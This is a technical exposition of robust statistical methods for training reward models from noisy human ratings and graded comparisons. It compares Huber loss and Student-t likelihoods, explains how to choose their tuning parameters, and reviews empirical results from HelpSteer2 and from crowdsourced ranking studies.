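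They raise the threshold as the data accumulate. If the errors have finite variance, it should grow like √n, apart from a logarithmic factor. In practice, they set it to c·s√(n/log n), where s is the standard deviation of the responses, and choose c from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 by cross-validation. With c = 1, the threshold is 4.7 standard deviations for 100 observations and 93 for 100,000, far above the classical 1.345.

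The estimate's error is of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of parameters. Reducing the allowed chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million widens the error bound by a factor of at most 1.7, provided that the threshold is set for that chance. The bound that Chebyshev's inequality gives for an ordinary mean with finite variance widens by a factor of 100. The noise can even have infinite variance if it has a finite moment of order 1 + δ for some δ between 0 and 1, although the estimate's error then shrinks more slowly, like n^(−δ/(1+δ)). Sun and colleagues proved that no estimator can improve on these rates by more than a logarithmic factor. Feng and Wu (2020), in *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, likewise conclude that the threshold must adapt to the sample size and the moments of the noise if the aim is to recover the mean.

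This kind of robustness suits data that are extreme but genuine. If the tenth rater in the example had read the scale backwards, 65 would be the wrong answer, and the estimate would approach it as the threshold grew. Sun and colleagues distinguish their setting from Huber's contamination model, in which some of the data do not come from the distribution of interest. A developer who suspects false ratings needs to keep the threshold low.

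### Extreme inputs

The most serious objection to the Huber loss is that it caps the effect of a residual but not the effect of an unusual input. In regression, an observation's effect on a slope is proportional to its input, so an observation with an extreme input, which statisticians call a leverage point, can still have a large effect.

In an example with the model y = βx and σ = 1, twenty observations have x = 1 and y = 10, so the correct slope is 10. One more has x = 100, and its response is recorded as 0 instead of 1,000. At the correct slope, the bad observation pulls the estimate down with a force of 1.345 × 100 = 134.5, while the other twenty can pull it up with at most 26.9 in total. The Huber slope is 0.003, even lower than the least-squares slope of 0.02.

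The t likelihood with ν = 3 can resist the bad observation. Its highest peak is at a slope of 9.98, because treating one observation as an outlier lowers the likelihood much less than treating twenty that way. But there is also a false peak near zero, and reweighting from the least-squares fit leads to it. Resistance also depends on how badly the wrong line fits the sound data. If the correct slope were 1, the twenty sound responses would lie only one σ from a flat line, and the highest t peak would be near zero. Moving the bad input further out has a similar effect, since the log-likelihood lost by rejecting that observation keeps growing, though only logarithmically.

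Mizera and Müller explain much of the difference between the two methods through the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad observations that can move an estimate without limit. If both inputs and responses can be corrupt, one bad observation can break the Huber estimate, just as it can break least squares. *Robust regression with covariate filtering (2020)* describes this as a classical result for convex M-estimators. If the inputs are correct, the Huber estimate of a straight line can withstand bad responses in at most about a quarter of the data. The Cauchy likelihood can withstand nearly half when the inputs all differ, which is the highest share possible for any estimator that shifts along with the data. Other t likelihoods match the Cauchy when σ is known, but when σ is estimated, Gagnon and Hayashi's limit of about 1/(ν+1) applies again, which is a quarter for ν = 3.

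Fox and Weisberg give a milder example from real data, a regression of the prestige of 45 occupations on income and education. Including ministers and railroad conductors lowers the least-squares income coefficient from 0.87 to 0.60. With all 45 occupations, the Huber estimate is 0.70 and the biweight estimate is 0.78. The Huber fit undoes less than half of the two occupations' effect, although nothing in the data proves that they should be ignored.

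*Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators (2015)* recommends generalised M-estimators for this problem, which give less weight to observations with extreme inputs. Mallows's version multiplies each observation's pull by √(1 − h), where h is the observation's leverage. Leverage ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much an observation's response determines its own fitted value under least squares. In the slope example, the bad observation has h = 0.998, so its weight is 0.045. This reduces its greatest pull from 134.5 to 6 and raises the estimated slope to 9.7.

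The weight is just as low when the observation is correct. A correct observation at x = 100 is by far the most informative of the twenty-one, so downweighting it nearly doubles the variance of the estimated slope. *Robust Linear Regression (2014)* notes this loss of efficiency and also that such estimators have a breakdown point of at most 1/(p+1), where p is the number of parameters, so even a linear output layer with a few thousand inputs would have almost no guaranteed protection. *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators (2000)* avoids the dependence on p by applying a t likelihood to residuals weighted according to the inputs, and the Cauchy version reaches a breakdown point of one half. Sun and colleagues instead cut off extreme input values before fitting.

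A reward model's inputs are the prompt and the answer. Their text is usually recorded correctly even when the rating is wrong, which resembles the case where the t likelihood does better. However, a network learns its representation of the text during training, so an answer's leverage can change as the network fits the answer's rating. The theorems about fixed inputs apply directly only if that representation is frozen.

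## Choosing the tail parameter, and how the two methods compare

The fits to the five ratings used ν = 3 for the t model and k = 1.345 for the Huber loss, both chosen in advance. Larger values can weaken or remove the protection against outliers. A t fit that estimates σ but fixes ν at 30 gives 54.4, close to the mean of 53.2, and a Huber threshold of 20σ, or 60 points, gives the mean.

### Ways to choose ν

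The simplest option is to fix ν at a small value, such as 4, which Gagnon and Hayashi recommend. According to Ng and colleagues, Lange, Little and Taylor advised fixing ν for small samples and estimating it for large ones.

The usual way to estimate ν is by profile likelihood. For each candidate ν, one finds the regression coefficients β and the scale σ that maximize the likelihood, then chooses the ν with the highest maximum. This treats the fitted β and σ as if they were the true values, which becomes a poor approximation when there are many coefficients.

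Cox and Reid proposed a correction in 1987. If ℓ(ν) is the profile log-likelihood, the adjusted version is

ℓ_adj(ν) = ℓ(ν) − ½·log|J(ν)|,

where J(ν) is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood with respect to β and σ, and |J(ν)| is its determinant. The determinant is large when the likelihood has a sharp peak in β and σ, so the correction penalises values of ν that owe their high likelihood to a very narrow peak. A familiar case is the variance in ordinary regression with p coefficients. The profile likelihood divides the sum of squared residuals by n, and the same correction, applied for β, changes the divisor to n − p.

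Bayesian statisticians give ν a prior distribution, but a flat prior over all ν up to infinity fails. As ν grows, the likelihood levels off at its value under normal errors, so the posterior has an infinite total. Fonseca, Ferreira and Migon (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis for the Student-t regression model*, note that improper priors may lead to improper posteriors, whereas proper priors may dominate the analysis. They studied two priors derived by Jeffreys's method from the information that data carry about the parameters. The "independence" version, which handles β separately, falls as 1/ν² for large ν, which is fast enough to keep the total finite and almost the same as a uniform prior on 1/ν.

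Fonseca and colleagues concluded that both Jeffreys priors give a proper posterior, but *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear regression model under Jeffreys priors* (2013) showed that the standard Jeffreys-rule prior does not. The 2013 paper also notes that statisticians have not agreed on a prior for ν. He, Sun and He (2021) derive an alternative family of reference priors in *Objective Bayesian Analysis for the Student-t Linear Regression* and check that the posteriors are proper. *Objective Prior for the Number of Degrees of Freedom* restricts ν to discrete values and truncates the prior where the t distribution is practically normal.

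If the t model gives the whole vector of errors a single multivariate t distribution, ν cannot be estimated. In the mixture view, all the ratings then share one precision u, so a data set contains only one draw of u and carries no information about how much u varies. Breusch, Robertson and Welsh show in *The emperor's new clothes* that this model is indistinguishable from the normal one for statistical inference. It therefore lacks the protection against outliers that comes from giving each rating its own u.

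### Infinite estimates and infinite likelihoods

The estimate of ν often runs to infinity. Ng and colleagues cite a condition for this from Fonseca and colleagues. Let z be the least-squares residuals divided by their root mean square. If the sum of (z² − 1)² is less than 2n, the profile likelihood is still rising as ν goes to infinity. Since z² averages 1, expanding the square reduces the condition to

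average of z⁴ < 3.

The average of z⁴ is the kurtosis of the residuals, which is 3 for a normal distribution. When the sample kurtosis is below 3, moving from normal errors to slightly heavier tails lowers the likelihood.

The kurtosis of a sample from a normal distribution can fall on either side of 3. Fiorentini, Sentana and Calzolari (2000), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Inference in Multivariate Conditionally Heteroskedastic Dynamic Regression Models*, show that in large samples with normal errors, the estimate of 1/ν is exactly zero about half the time. They also warn that the likelihood is often rather flat near the normal end, even in large samples. By their formulas, an unrestricted estimate of 1/ν near that end has a standard error of about √(2/(3n)), where n is the number of observations. With 100 observations this is 0.08, so ν = 12 is only about one standard error from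 ν = ∞.

An infinite estimate does no harm if the errors really are normal, since the fit is then least squares, the most efficient choice. Very small values of ν cause a worse problem. Suppose that the fit passes exactly through s of the n observations and σ shrinks towards zero. Each observation on the fit contributes a factor of 1/σ to the likelihood, and each of the others contributes a factor of σ^ν, the same factor that causes partial rejection. The likelihood is then proportional to

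σ^(ν(n − s) − s),

which goes to infinity whenever ν < s/(n − s). A regression with p coefficients can normally pass through p observations, so the likelihood has no maximum if ν can go below p/(n − p). Fernández and Steel (1997), in *Multivariate Student-t Regression Models*, accordingly call global maximisation of the likelihood "a vacuous exercise".

The five ratings are a small example of this problem. With the centre and σ refitted for each error model, the log-likelihood is −23.0 under normal errors, −21.3 at ν = 3, −18.5 at ν = 1 and −18.2 at ν = 0.5. Below ν = 0.25, the log-likelihood has no upper limit. A program that maximised it over ν could fit one rating exactly and treat the other four as outliers.

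Rounded data make this worse. If six of ten raters give an answer a 4, a fit at 4 matches six observations exactly, and the likelihood is unbounded for every ν below 1.5. Fernández and Steel recommend treating each recorded value as a range, such as 3.5 to 4.5 for a 4. The likelihood is then a product of probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1.

The Cox–Reid correction also helps, because it removes the infinite peak in the likelihood. Near an exact fit through p observations, |J(ν)| grows like σ^(−2(p + 1)), so the correction multiplies the likelihood by σ^(p + 1). This changes the exponent of σ from ν(n − p) − p to ν(n − p) + 1, which is positive for every ν.

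### Outliers and the estimate of ν

Outliers can affect ν when it is estimated from the data that contain them. In *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Lucas examines whether a t fit is still robust in that case. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ν contains the term −½·log(1 + r²/(νσ²)), which decreases without bound as the residual r grows. A single observation can therefore shift the estimates of ν and σ by any amount, though its influence grows only logarithmically with r. If the errors are symmetric, its effect on the estimated centre remains bounded, but its effect on the centre's standard error is unbounded unless the errors follow a t distribution.

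An outlier lowers the estimate of ν, and a lower ν reduces the outlier's weight, so the error in ν is in a safe direction for estimating the centre. To see what happens in practice, Lucas simulated 400 samples of 25 observations from each of seven distributions. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated centre for five of them:

| Errors | Mean | t, ν estimated | t, ν = 5 | t, ν = 1 |
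|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.205 | 0.209 | 0.213 | 0.259 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.340 | 0.258 | 0.251 | 0.260 |
| Cauchy | 29.1 | 0.289 | 0.383 | 0.280 |
| 90% normal with variance 1/9, 10% normal with variance 9 | 0.206 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Chi-squared with 2 degrees of freedom, shifted to mean zero | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.360 | 0.380 |

For the four symmetric distributions, estimating ν performs almost as well as using the better of the two fixed values, but the estimates of ν themselves are poor. With normal errors, at least half of them reached the program's upper limit of 695. In the mixture, the median estimate was 1.7, even though nine in ten observations came from a single normal distribution. Lucas concludes that the theoretical weakness has limited practical importance, but that one should not read the estimate as the true ν when the data contain outliers.

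The results are less reassuring for asymmetric errors, because the centre varies more when ν is estimated than when it is fixed at either value. A t fit to these errors converges to −0.51 if ν = 5 and to −0.77 if ν = 1, so the target moves when the estimate of ν changes from sample to sample. This matters for ratings, where mistakes such as reading the scale backwards can be one-sided.

### Choosing k

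The conventional k = 1.345 is based on the Huber estimate's efficiency on clean data. Someone who expects a particular share of bad observations can use Huber's worst-case formula instead, which gives k = 2 if about 1% are bad, k = 1 for 14% and k = 0.7 for 29%. The formula requires a guess at that share, but the same guess would also help in choosing ν.

One can also choose the threshold k from the data, by using the residuals to estimate V, the variance factor of the Huber estimate, at each k and taking the k with the smallest estimated V. Such rules risk understating the variance, because the smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too small. Lucas tried a similar rule for the t model, choosing ν to minimise the estimated standard error of the centre. With normal errors, the average reported standard error was 0.176, while the estimates actually varied by 0.241. The reported figure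 was too low for every distribution in the study.

Cross-validation chooses the k that best predicts held-out data, so it doesn't rely on estimated standard errors. But the held-out data also contain bad ratings, which can dominate the choice of k if prediction is measured by squared error. The measure therefore has to be robust too.

Sun, Zhou and Fan increase the threshold with the sample size because they want to recover a mean under asymmetric errors. That reason doesn't apply when errors are symmetric, because the Huber estimate then centres on the right value at any threshold. *Computationally Efficient and Statistically Optimal Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) analyses the Huber loss assuming that the noise is symmetric and that there is a limit on how concentrated it is. According to the paper, theory without such conditions on the noise density gives an error rate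 slower than 1/n.

### A direct comparison

Ng and colleagues compared the two methods in linear regressions, most with 500 simulated data sets per setting. They estimated ν by profile likelihood, by adjusted profile likelihood and with the independence Jeffreys prior, and also tried fixed values from 1 to 30. For the Huber loss, they used a program that chooses k from the data, and in the latest version they also tried fixed values. They judged each method by the error in its regression coefficients.

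Their first design used a classic data set on an industrial process, with 21 observations and four coefficients: an intercept and one each for air flow, temperature and acid concentration. They took the least-squares coefficients as the truth and generated new responses with t errors, ν = 2. Then they extended the data to 210 observations and 40, 80 or 120 predictors. Further simulations used t or normal errors, with 4 predictors and 20 or 500 observations, and with 50 predictors and 100 observations.

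The contamination experiments replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the standard normal errors with draws from one of three distributions: a normal with variance 9, a chi-squared with 4 degrees of freedom shifted to mean zero, or a t with ν = 2. A fourth kind, "two-point" contamination, replaced the response itself with −5 or 5. All four were run with 100 observations and 3 predictors, and again with 300 observations and 80 predictors.

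The table shows which method had the smaller error when each chose its own tuning parameter, with the adjusted likelihood supplying ν:

| Errors | Observations | Predictors | Smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| t, ν = 2 (industrial data) | 21 | 4 | Huber, slightly |
| t, ν = 2 (extended data) | 210 | 40 or 80 | t |
| t, ν = 2 (extended data) | 210 | 120 | Huber |
| t, ν = 2 (simulated) | 20 or 500 | 4 | t, slightly |
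| t, ν = 2 (simulated) | 100 | 50 | Huber |
| Normal | 20 or 500 | 4 | t |
| Normal | 100 | 50 | t |
| Normal, chi-squared or t contamination, 10–30% | 100 | 3 | t |
| Normal, chi-squared or t contamination, 10–30% | 300 | 80 | t |
| Two-point contamination, 10% | 300 | 80 | t |
| Two-point contamination, 30% | 300 | 80 | Huber |

The t model does better than the Huber loss in most of these comparisons, including those with purely normal errors, where least squares was best and the adjusted t fit was second. However, part of the Huber loss's disadvantage comes from choosing k automatically. With 80 predictors and chi-squared or t contamination, the best fixed values of k gave errors close to those of the adjusted t fit. With 3 predictors, choosing k from the data was not consistently better than fixing it. The results therefore depend on the tuning procedures as well as the losses, and the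 procedure for choosing ν was more reliable than the one for k.

Fixing ν also worked well. When the errors followed a t distribution with ν = 2 and there were fewer than about half as many predictors as observations, the best fixed values were 2, 3 or 4, and slightly different values did almost as well. For the 21 observations, the adjusted estimate did only about as well as fixing ν at 6. Ng and colleagues still prefer to estimate ν, because the same procedure adapts to normal errors, where a small fixed value wastes information.

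Under two-point contamination, the t model did well with 3 predictors and badly with 80 because the bad residuals were distributed differently. In the small regression, the true coefficients were 1, 5 and 10, so responses typically varied by about 11 on either side of zero. Replacing a response with 5 could leave a residual of almost any size, and the bad residuals formed a broad, heavy tail. In the large regression, all the true coefficients were zero, so every bad observation had an error of exactly −5 or 5, and the errors formed two clusters with no tail beyond them.

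The kurtosis of the errors in the large regression is 5.6 at 10% contamination, 3.8 at 20% and 2.8 at 30%. At 30%, it is low enough that the likelihood is still rising as ν goes to infinity. Ng and colleagues found that the adjusted likelihood overestimated ν as contamination rose, and that the resulting fit was similar to one with ν = 30. At 30% contamination, the t fits with estimated ν did about as badly as least squares.

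Most fixed values of ν did no better at 30%. When σ is unknown, the t model's limit is about 1/(ν + 1), which is below 30% for every ν above 2.3. A Huber fit that takes its scale from the median absolute residual has an advantage here because, before any fitting, the two lumps raise that scale only to about 1.6, while they raise the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 2.9. The lumps are also symmetric, so their capped pulls tend to cancel.

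### Outliers that disappear into the fit

The number of predictors also affects how well one can estimate ν. Ng and colleagues tested this with 300 observations, t errors of ν = 2 and between 1 and 80 predictors. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error:

| Predictors | Average estimate, profile likelihood | Typical error | Average estimate, adjusted likelihood | Typical error |
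|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.35 | 2.09 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 0.34 | 2.09 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 2.11 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 1.64 | 0.60 | 2.16 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 0.62 | 1.45 | 2.31 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 2.63 | 0.91 |

With up to 20 predictors, the two likelihoods do about equally well. With 80, the profile likelihood's average estimate of ν is 0.32. The likelihood is unbounded when ν is below p/(n − p) = 80/220 = 0.36, so the program was probably moving toward a point where the likelihood is infinite. Starting the search from the true ν did not solve the problem, and the typical error with 60 predictors was still 1.27. Estimates using the Jeffreys prior were about as poor as the profile likelihood's.

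The adjusted likelihood avoids the infinite peak but tends to overestimate ν. Ng and colleagues offer an explanation when they discuss the case with 210 observations and 120 predictors, where the best fixed ν was 7 although the errors had ν = 2. A model with so many coefficients can partly fit the extreme observations, so their residuals are smaller than their errors. The residuals as a whole then look closer to normal than the errors do.

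A rough calculation of the effect is possible for least squares. If all observations have similar leverage, it is about h = p/n, where p is the number of predictors and n the number of observations. Each residual is then 1 − h times the observation's own error, plus a sum of small multiples of the other errors, which tends towards a normal distribution. The observation's own error accounts for a share 1 − h of the residual's variance. If the errors have finite kurtosis, the excess over 3 is multiplied by about (1 − h)². With 210 observations, the residuals keep about 66% of the excess with 40 predictors, 38% with 80 and 18% with 120.

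The problem is worse with few observations. An earlier version of the paper by Ng and colleagues reports trial runs with 100 observations. With 40 predictors, more than a fifth of the adjusted estimates of ν that converged were above 10, although the true value was 2. With 60 predictors, the likelihood was too flat to use in 55% of the runs.

The value of ν estimated from a reward model's training residuals could be badly wrong if the network follows individual ratings too closely. If it matches every training rating exactly, σ can shrink to zero, which makes the likelihood infinite for every ν, and even under normal errors. Reward models usually have far more parameters than there are labels, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of how closely a network follows individual ratings. Early stopping, a penalty on large weights or a frozen base model can all keep it from fitting outliers.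 The experiments concern linear regressions without regularisation, so their results may not apply to reward models. Briegel and Tresp's very small networks did well even with ν re-estimated in every round. Estimating ν from the residuals on ratings left out of training is a sensible precaution, because the network has not been fitted to those ratings.

### Regularisation and the Huber threshold

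Huber's optimality results assume many observations per coefficient. Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, studied what happens when the number of observations n and the number of predictors d are both large and of similar size. They added a ridge penalty to the Huber loss,

sum of Huber losses + (λ/2)·(sum of squared coefficients),

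where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The predictors were normal, and a share of the errors came from a heavy-tailed distribution. As a benchmark, they calculated the smallest error possible for any method that knows the distributions of the errors and the coefficients.

With a small, fixed λ, the Huber loss fell short of the benchmark even at its best threshold. Tuning λ as well as the threshold brought it to the benchmark, or very close to it, at every level of contamination. The shortfall disappears as n/d grows, in agreement with the classical theory.

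The best threshold also changed abruptly with the amount of data. For small λ, the error had two minima as a function of the threshold, one at a tiny value comparable to λ and one at an ordinary value. As n/d increased, the better of the two switched from the tiny threshold to the ordinary one. This is probably because a tiny threshold k makes the Huber loss almost equal to k|r|. Dividing the objective by k then leaves the absolute residuals plus a penalty of strength λ/k, which is no longer small. Lowering the threshold therefore compensates for a penalty that is too weak, and this is no longer needed once there is enough data.

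These results come from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not mathematically rigorous, but they matched simulations with 1,000 predictors. The setting favours the ridge penalty because Adomaityte and colleagues drew the true coefficients from a normal distribution, which is the prior that penalty implies.

Their theory covers only convex losses, so they did not test a t likelihood directly. But the heavy-tailed errors in their main experiments follow scaled t distributions, with ν = 1.6 in one case and 2.2 in the other. When all the errors come from such a distribution, the benchmark is a Bayesian t model with the correct ν, scale and prior. In this setting, a Huber fit with a well-chosen threshold and penalty does as well as the ideal t model, or nearly so. Ng used no penalty in either the t fits or the Huber fits, so the Huber loss's advantage at 100 observations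 with 50 predictors and at 210 with 120 may not hold for models trained with a penalty.

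## Ratings and graded comparisons

Student-t errors and the Huber loss both need observations on a numerical scale, which some human feedback provides. Workers may rate one answer at a time or state how much better one answer is than another. The residual is then the usual difference between the observed and predicted values, so a developer can use either method without adapting it to A-or-B labels.

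### Training on ratings

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses both ratings and graded comparisons. Three to five workers saw each prompt with two answers. They rated each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on a five-point scale, coded as 0 to 4 in the training data. They then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

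A regression reward model trained on the ratings has the usual design, except that its last layer predicts a rating for each quality, or for helpfulness alone. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and recorded ratings, which amounts to assuming normal errors. A developer would only have to change the loss function to assume Student-t errors or use the Huber loss instead.

Wang and colleagues kept squared error, as did Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. That paper also cites a reward model that uses quantile regression. For the median, the quantile loss is proportional to the absolute residual, so it caps each rating's influence on the fit, much as the Huber loss with a very small threshold does. None of this work tests a Huber or Student-t loss on ratings, so the case for using one there rests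 on theory and on smaller models.

Before training, HelpSteer2 removed outlying ratings of each answer and averaged the rest. This trimming compares a rating with other people's ratings of the same answer, so it needs several ratings per answer. A robust loss can work with just one, because it compares the rating with the model's prediction, which also draws on ratings of similar answers.

Wang and colleagues tested trimming on stated preferences, coded from −3 to 3. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair of answers and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs. Their best model trained on the remaining data scored 93.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, before a final step that extrapolated its weights. Restoring the discarded pairs lowered the score to 92.7%, and using all the labels instead of the closest three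 lowered it further to 92.3%. Trimming also raised a standard measure of agreement between workers from 0.49 to 0.84, but this is weaker evidence of quality because removing the labels that disagree most is bound to raise agreement.

### What a bounded scale changes

On a scale from 0 to 4, no residual can exceed 4 as long as the prediction stays on the scale. Robustness depends on how large the largest residual is relative to σ. In the earlier example with σ = 3, the rating of 5 out of 100 was 20σ from the others. If σ = 1 on the 0–4 scale, no rating can be more than 4σ from the prediction.

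Suppose that four people rate an answer 3, 3, 3 and 4, and a fifth gives it 0. With σ = 1, k = 1.345 and ν = 3, the estimates are:

| Method | Without the 0 | With the 0 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.25 | 2.60 | 0.65 |
| Huber | 3.25 | 2.91 | 0.34 |
| Student-t | 3.22 | 3.00 | 0.22 |

The bad rating shifts even the mean only a little, and the robust methods remove a smaller share of the shift than they did on the 100-point scale. There, the t model reduced a shift of 12 points to about 0.2, whereas here it reduces the shift only by a factor of three, because a 0 among 3s is unusual but still plausible under the t model. The t pull peaks at 1.15 for a residual of 1.7 and is still 1.0 at a residual of 3.

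Errors become one-sided near the ends of the scale. The average coherence rating in HelpSteer2 is 3.64 on a scale of 0 to 4, and a rating of an answer that deserves that score can be too high by at most 0.36 but too low by as much as 3.64. Huber's worst-case guarantee assumes symmetric contamination, so it doesn't cover the best and worst answers, which matter most when a developer optimises against the score.

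However, one-sided errors need not change the order of the answers. If a share ε of ratings are uniformly random, an answer that deserves a rating of q receives an average of (1 − ε)q + 2ε. With ε = 0.1, a 4 becomes 3.8 and a 1 becomes 1.1. If the same share of raters instead read the scale backwards, the average is (1 − 2ε)q + 4ε, so a 4 becomes 3.6 and a 1 becomes 1.2. Both formulas preserve the ranking (the second as long as ε is below one half), and best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking. Training with squared error can therefore still rank the answers correctly when careless ratings are spread evenly over them, although the smaller gaps take more data to detect.

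The danger is greater when raters make most of their mistakes on one kind of answer. If 30% of raters misread the scale for that kind, an answer that deserves a 4 averages 2.8 and falls below a correctly rated 3 of another kind. A robust fit could help if the false ratings are a minority and lie far enough from the correct ones.

The limit on residuals also fails if the model's predictions fall outside the rating scale. Wang and colleagues tried starting regression from a model already trained on comparisons, whose scores ran from about −35 to 5, so some initial residuals could be nearly 40. The resulting model scored 92.2%, against 93.0% for regression started from the ordinary language model, and they suggest that the very large initial losses caused the gap. A Huber loss would have capped the influence of those residuals. A t loss with a small σ would have made their influence very weak,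 which would be a poor start because the errors were in the predictions rather than the ratings.

### Harsh raters

A rater who marks every answer one point too low produces no outliers. With σ = 1, a residual of −1 is inside the Huber threshold, and the t model gives it a weight of exactly 1. Both methods therefore give the low ratings full weight, however many the rater supplies.

Strict raters do little harm if every answer gets the same mix of raters, since all the averages fall together, but they do matter if different raters handle different subjects. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe a public platform for judging which videos should be widely recommended. They worried that very rigorous reviewers might give a mathematics video a worse reliability score than less demanding reviewers would give a video on another topic.

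One remedy is to estimate each rater's habit along with the scores:

y = f(x) + b_j + σe,

where b_j is the amount by which rater j tends to mark high or low. To separate b_j from the quality of the answers, different raters must have judged some of the same answers, or at least similar ones. Another remedy is to have the same person judge both answers, because b_j cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. Tournesol does this by asking contributors to compare two videos on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 means that they are equally good.

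Comparison does not cancel every difference in how people use the scale, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". The Huber loss caps the influence of each rating separately, so the influence of someone who submits a thousand extreme ratings can still add up. Tournesol also follows the principle "one contributor, one unit force", which limits the influence of each person as well as each judgement.

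### Regression against Bradley–Terry training

Because the same workers rated and compared the same answers, Wang and colleagues could test regression against Bradley–Terry training on matched data. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores how strong a preference is, so they also tried two losses that use it. Let g be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let m be the margin as before. The losses are

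scaled: g·log(1 + exp(−m)),

margin: log(1 + exp(−(m − g))).

The scaled loss has the same effect as entering a "much better" comparison three times. The margin loss shifts the loss curve to push the model towards a score difference larger than g. If the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher but the worker called it much better, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13.

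All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The table gives their RewardBench scores, with a second column for Bradley–Terry models that had first been through regression on helpfulness:

| Training | Directly from Llama | After regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
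| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss perform about equally well, and combining them works best. Ratings and stated preferences seem to carry somewhat different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, workers still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. When the researchers derived comparisons from the ratings instead of using the stated preferences, the second stage of training brought no improvement. The researchers picked the reported checkpoints partly by their RewardBench scores, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

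The choice of language model can matter more than the choice of loss. Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 data, using both regression and Bradley–Terry losses. Replacing the usual Llama model with the best model of similar size improved performance by 3 to 14%. The advantage of the scaled loss over the margin loss is more consistent. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on three smaller language models and two data sets, and the scaled loss had the higher RewardBench average in five of the six cases.

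Using the stated strength also changes how much a wrong label can affect training. If a worker mistakenly calls the worse answer much better, and the model scores the other answer 3 higher, the pull on the margin is 0.95 under the ordinary loss, almost 1 under the margin loss and 2.86 under the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues still expect the scaled loss to be more robust, because people make more mistakes when the answers differ only slightly, and those labels get the least weight. That is plausible for close calls, but a worker can confuse the two answers at any stated strength, and Wang and colleagues did not test the losses on deliberately corrupted labels.

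### A correction for each comparison

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, applied the Huber loss to comparisons collected from online crowds. They record each comparison of items i and j as a number y, such as 3 if i is much better or −1 if it is slightly worse, and assume that

y = s_i − s_j + c + e.

Here s_i and s_j are the items' scores, e is a normal error, and c is a correction that is zero for most comparisons. They choose the scores and the corrections together to minimise the sum over all comparisons of

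½(y − (s_i − s_j) − c)² + λ|c|.

Without the last term, the corrections could fit every label perfectly and the scores would be arbitrary. The absolute-value penalty comes from the LASSO, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The combined method is called Huber-LASSO.

Least squares with a correction c for each comparison, penalized by λ|c|, gives the same scores as the Huber loss. To prove this, we hold the scores fixed and write r = y − (s_i − s_j), where y is the graded label and s_i and s_j are the scores of the two responses. Each correction then appears in only one term, ½(r − c)² + λ|c|, whose slope with respect to c is c − r + λ when c is positive and c − r − λ when c is negative.

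- If |r| ≤ λ, the slope is positive for every positive c and negative for every negative c. The best correction is zero, and the term equals r²/2.
- If r > λ, the slope is zero at c = r − λ. Substituting this value gives λ²/2 + λ(r − λ) = λr − λ²/2.
- If r < −λ, the same argument gives c = r + λ and a value of λ|r| − λ²/2.

These are the two pieces of the Huber loss with its threshold at λ. Substituting the best corrections leaves the problem of choosing the scores that minimise the total Huber loss. The method also identifies outliers, because only comparisons beyond the threshold have nonzero corrections.

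The proof shows the source of the method's known bias. With λ = 1, a comparison with a residual of 4 receives a correction of 3, so a residual of 1 remains and still influences the scores. Xu and colleagues remove the bias by deleting the flagged comparisons and refitting with least squares, or by using a different algorithm that approaches the same answer. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2017) instead applies a fixed penalty λ to any nonzero correction, whatever its size. Each term then becomes the smaller of r²/2 and λ, so a distant outlier has no influence on the scores. The paper's algorithms performed about as well as Huber-LASSO and ran nearly 8 times faster, or 90 times faster when given the number of outliers, but the problem is no longer convex.

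Choosing λ is difficult because ordinary cross-validation works badly. Each held-out comparison has its own correction, and the training data contain no information about it. The 2014 paper therefore recommends lowering λ gradually from a very high value and noting the order in which corrections become nonzero. The earlier a comparison's correction becomes nonzero, the more suspicious the comparison is.

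To test this ordering, Xu, Xiong and colleagues simulated comparisons among 16 items and reversed a share of them at random. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen reversed comparison looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Reversed share | 1,000 comparisons | 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.996 | 0.999 |
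| 30% | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 |

Detection is excellent with up to 30% of comparisons reversed, but the test is easy. Every other comparison follows the true order, so no errors arise from items being close in quality. Sixteen items form only 120 pairs, so even the smaller data set has about eight comparisons per pair. Reward-model data usually have far fewer judgements per pair, and most answers appear in only one pair.

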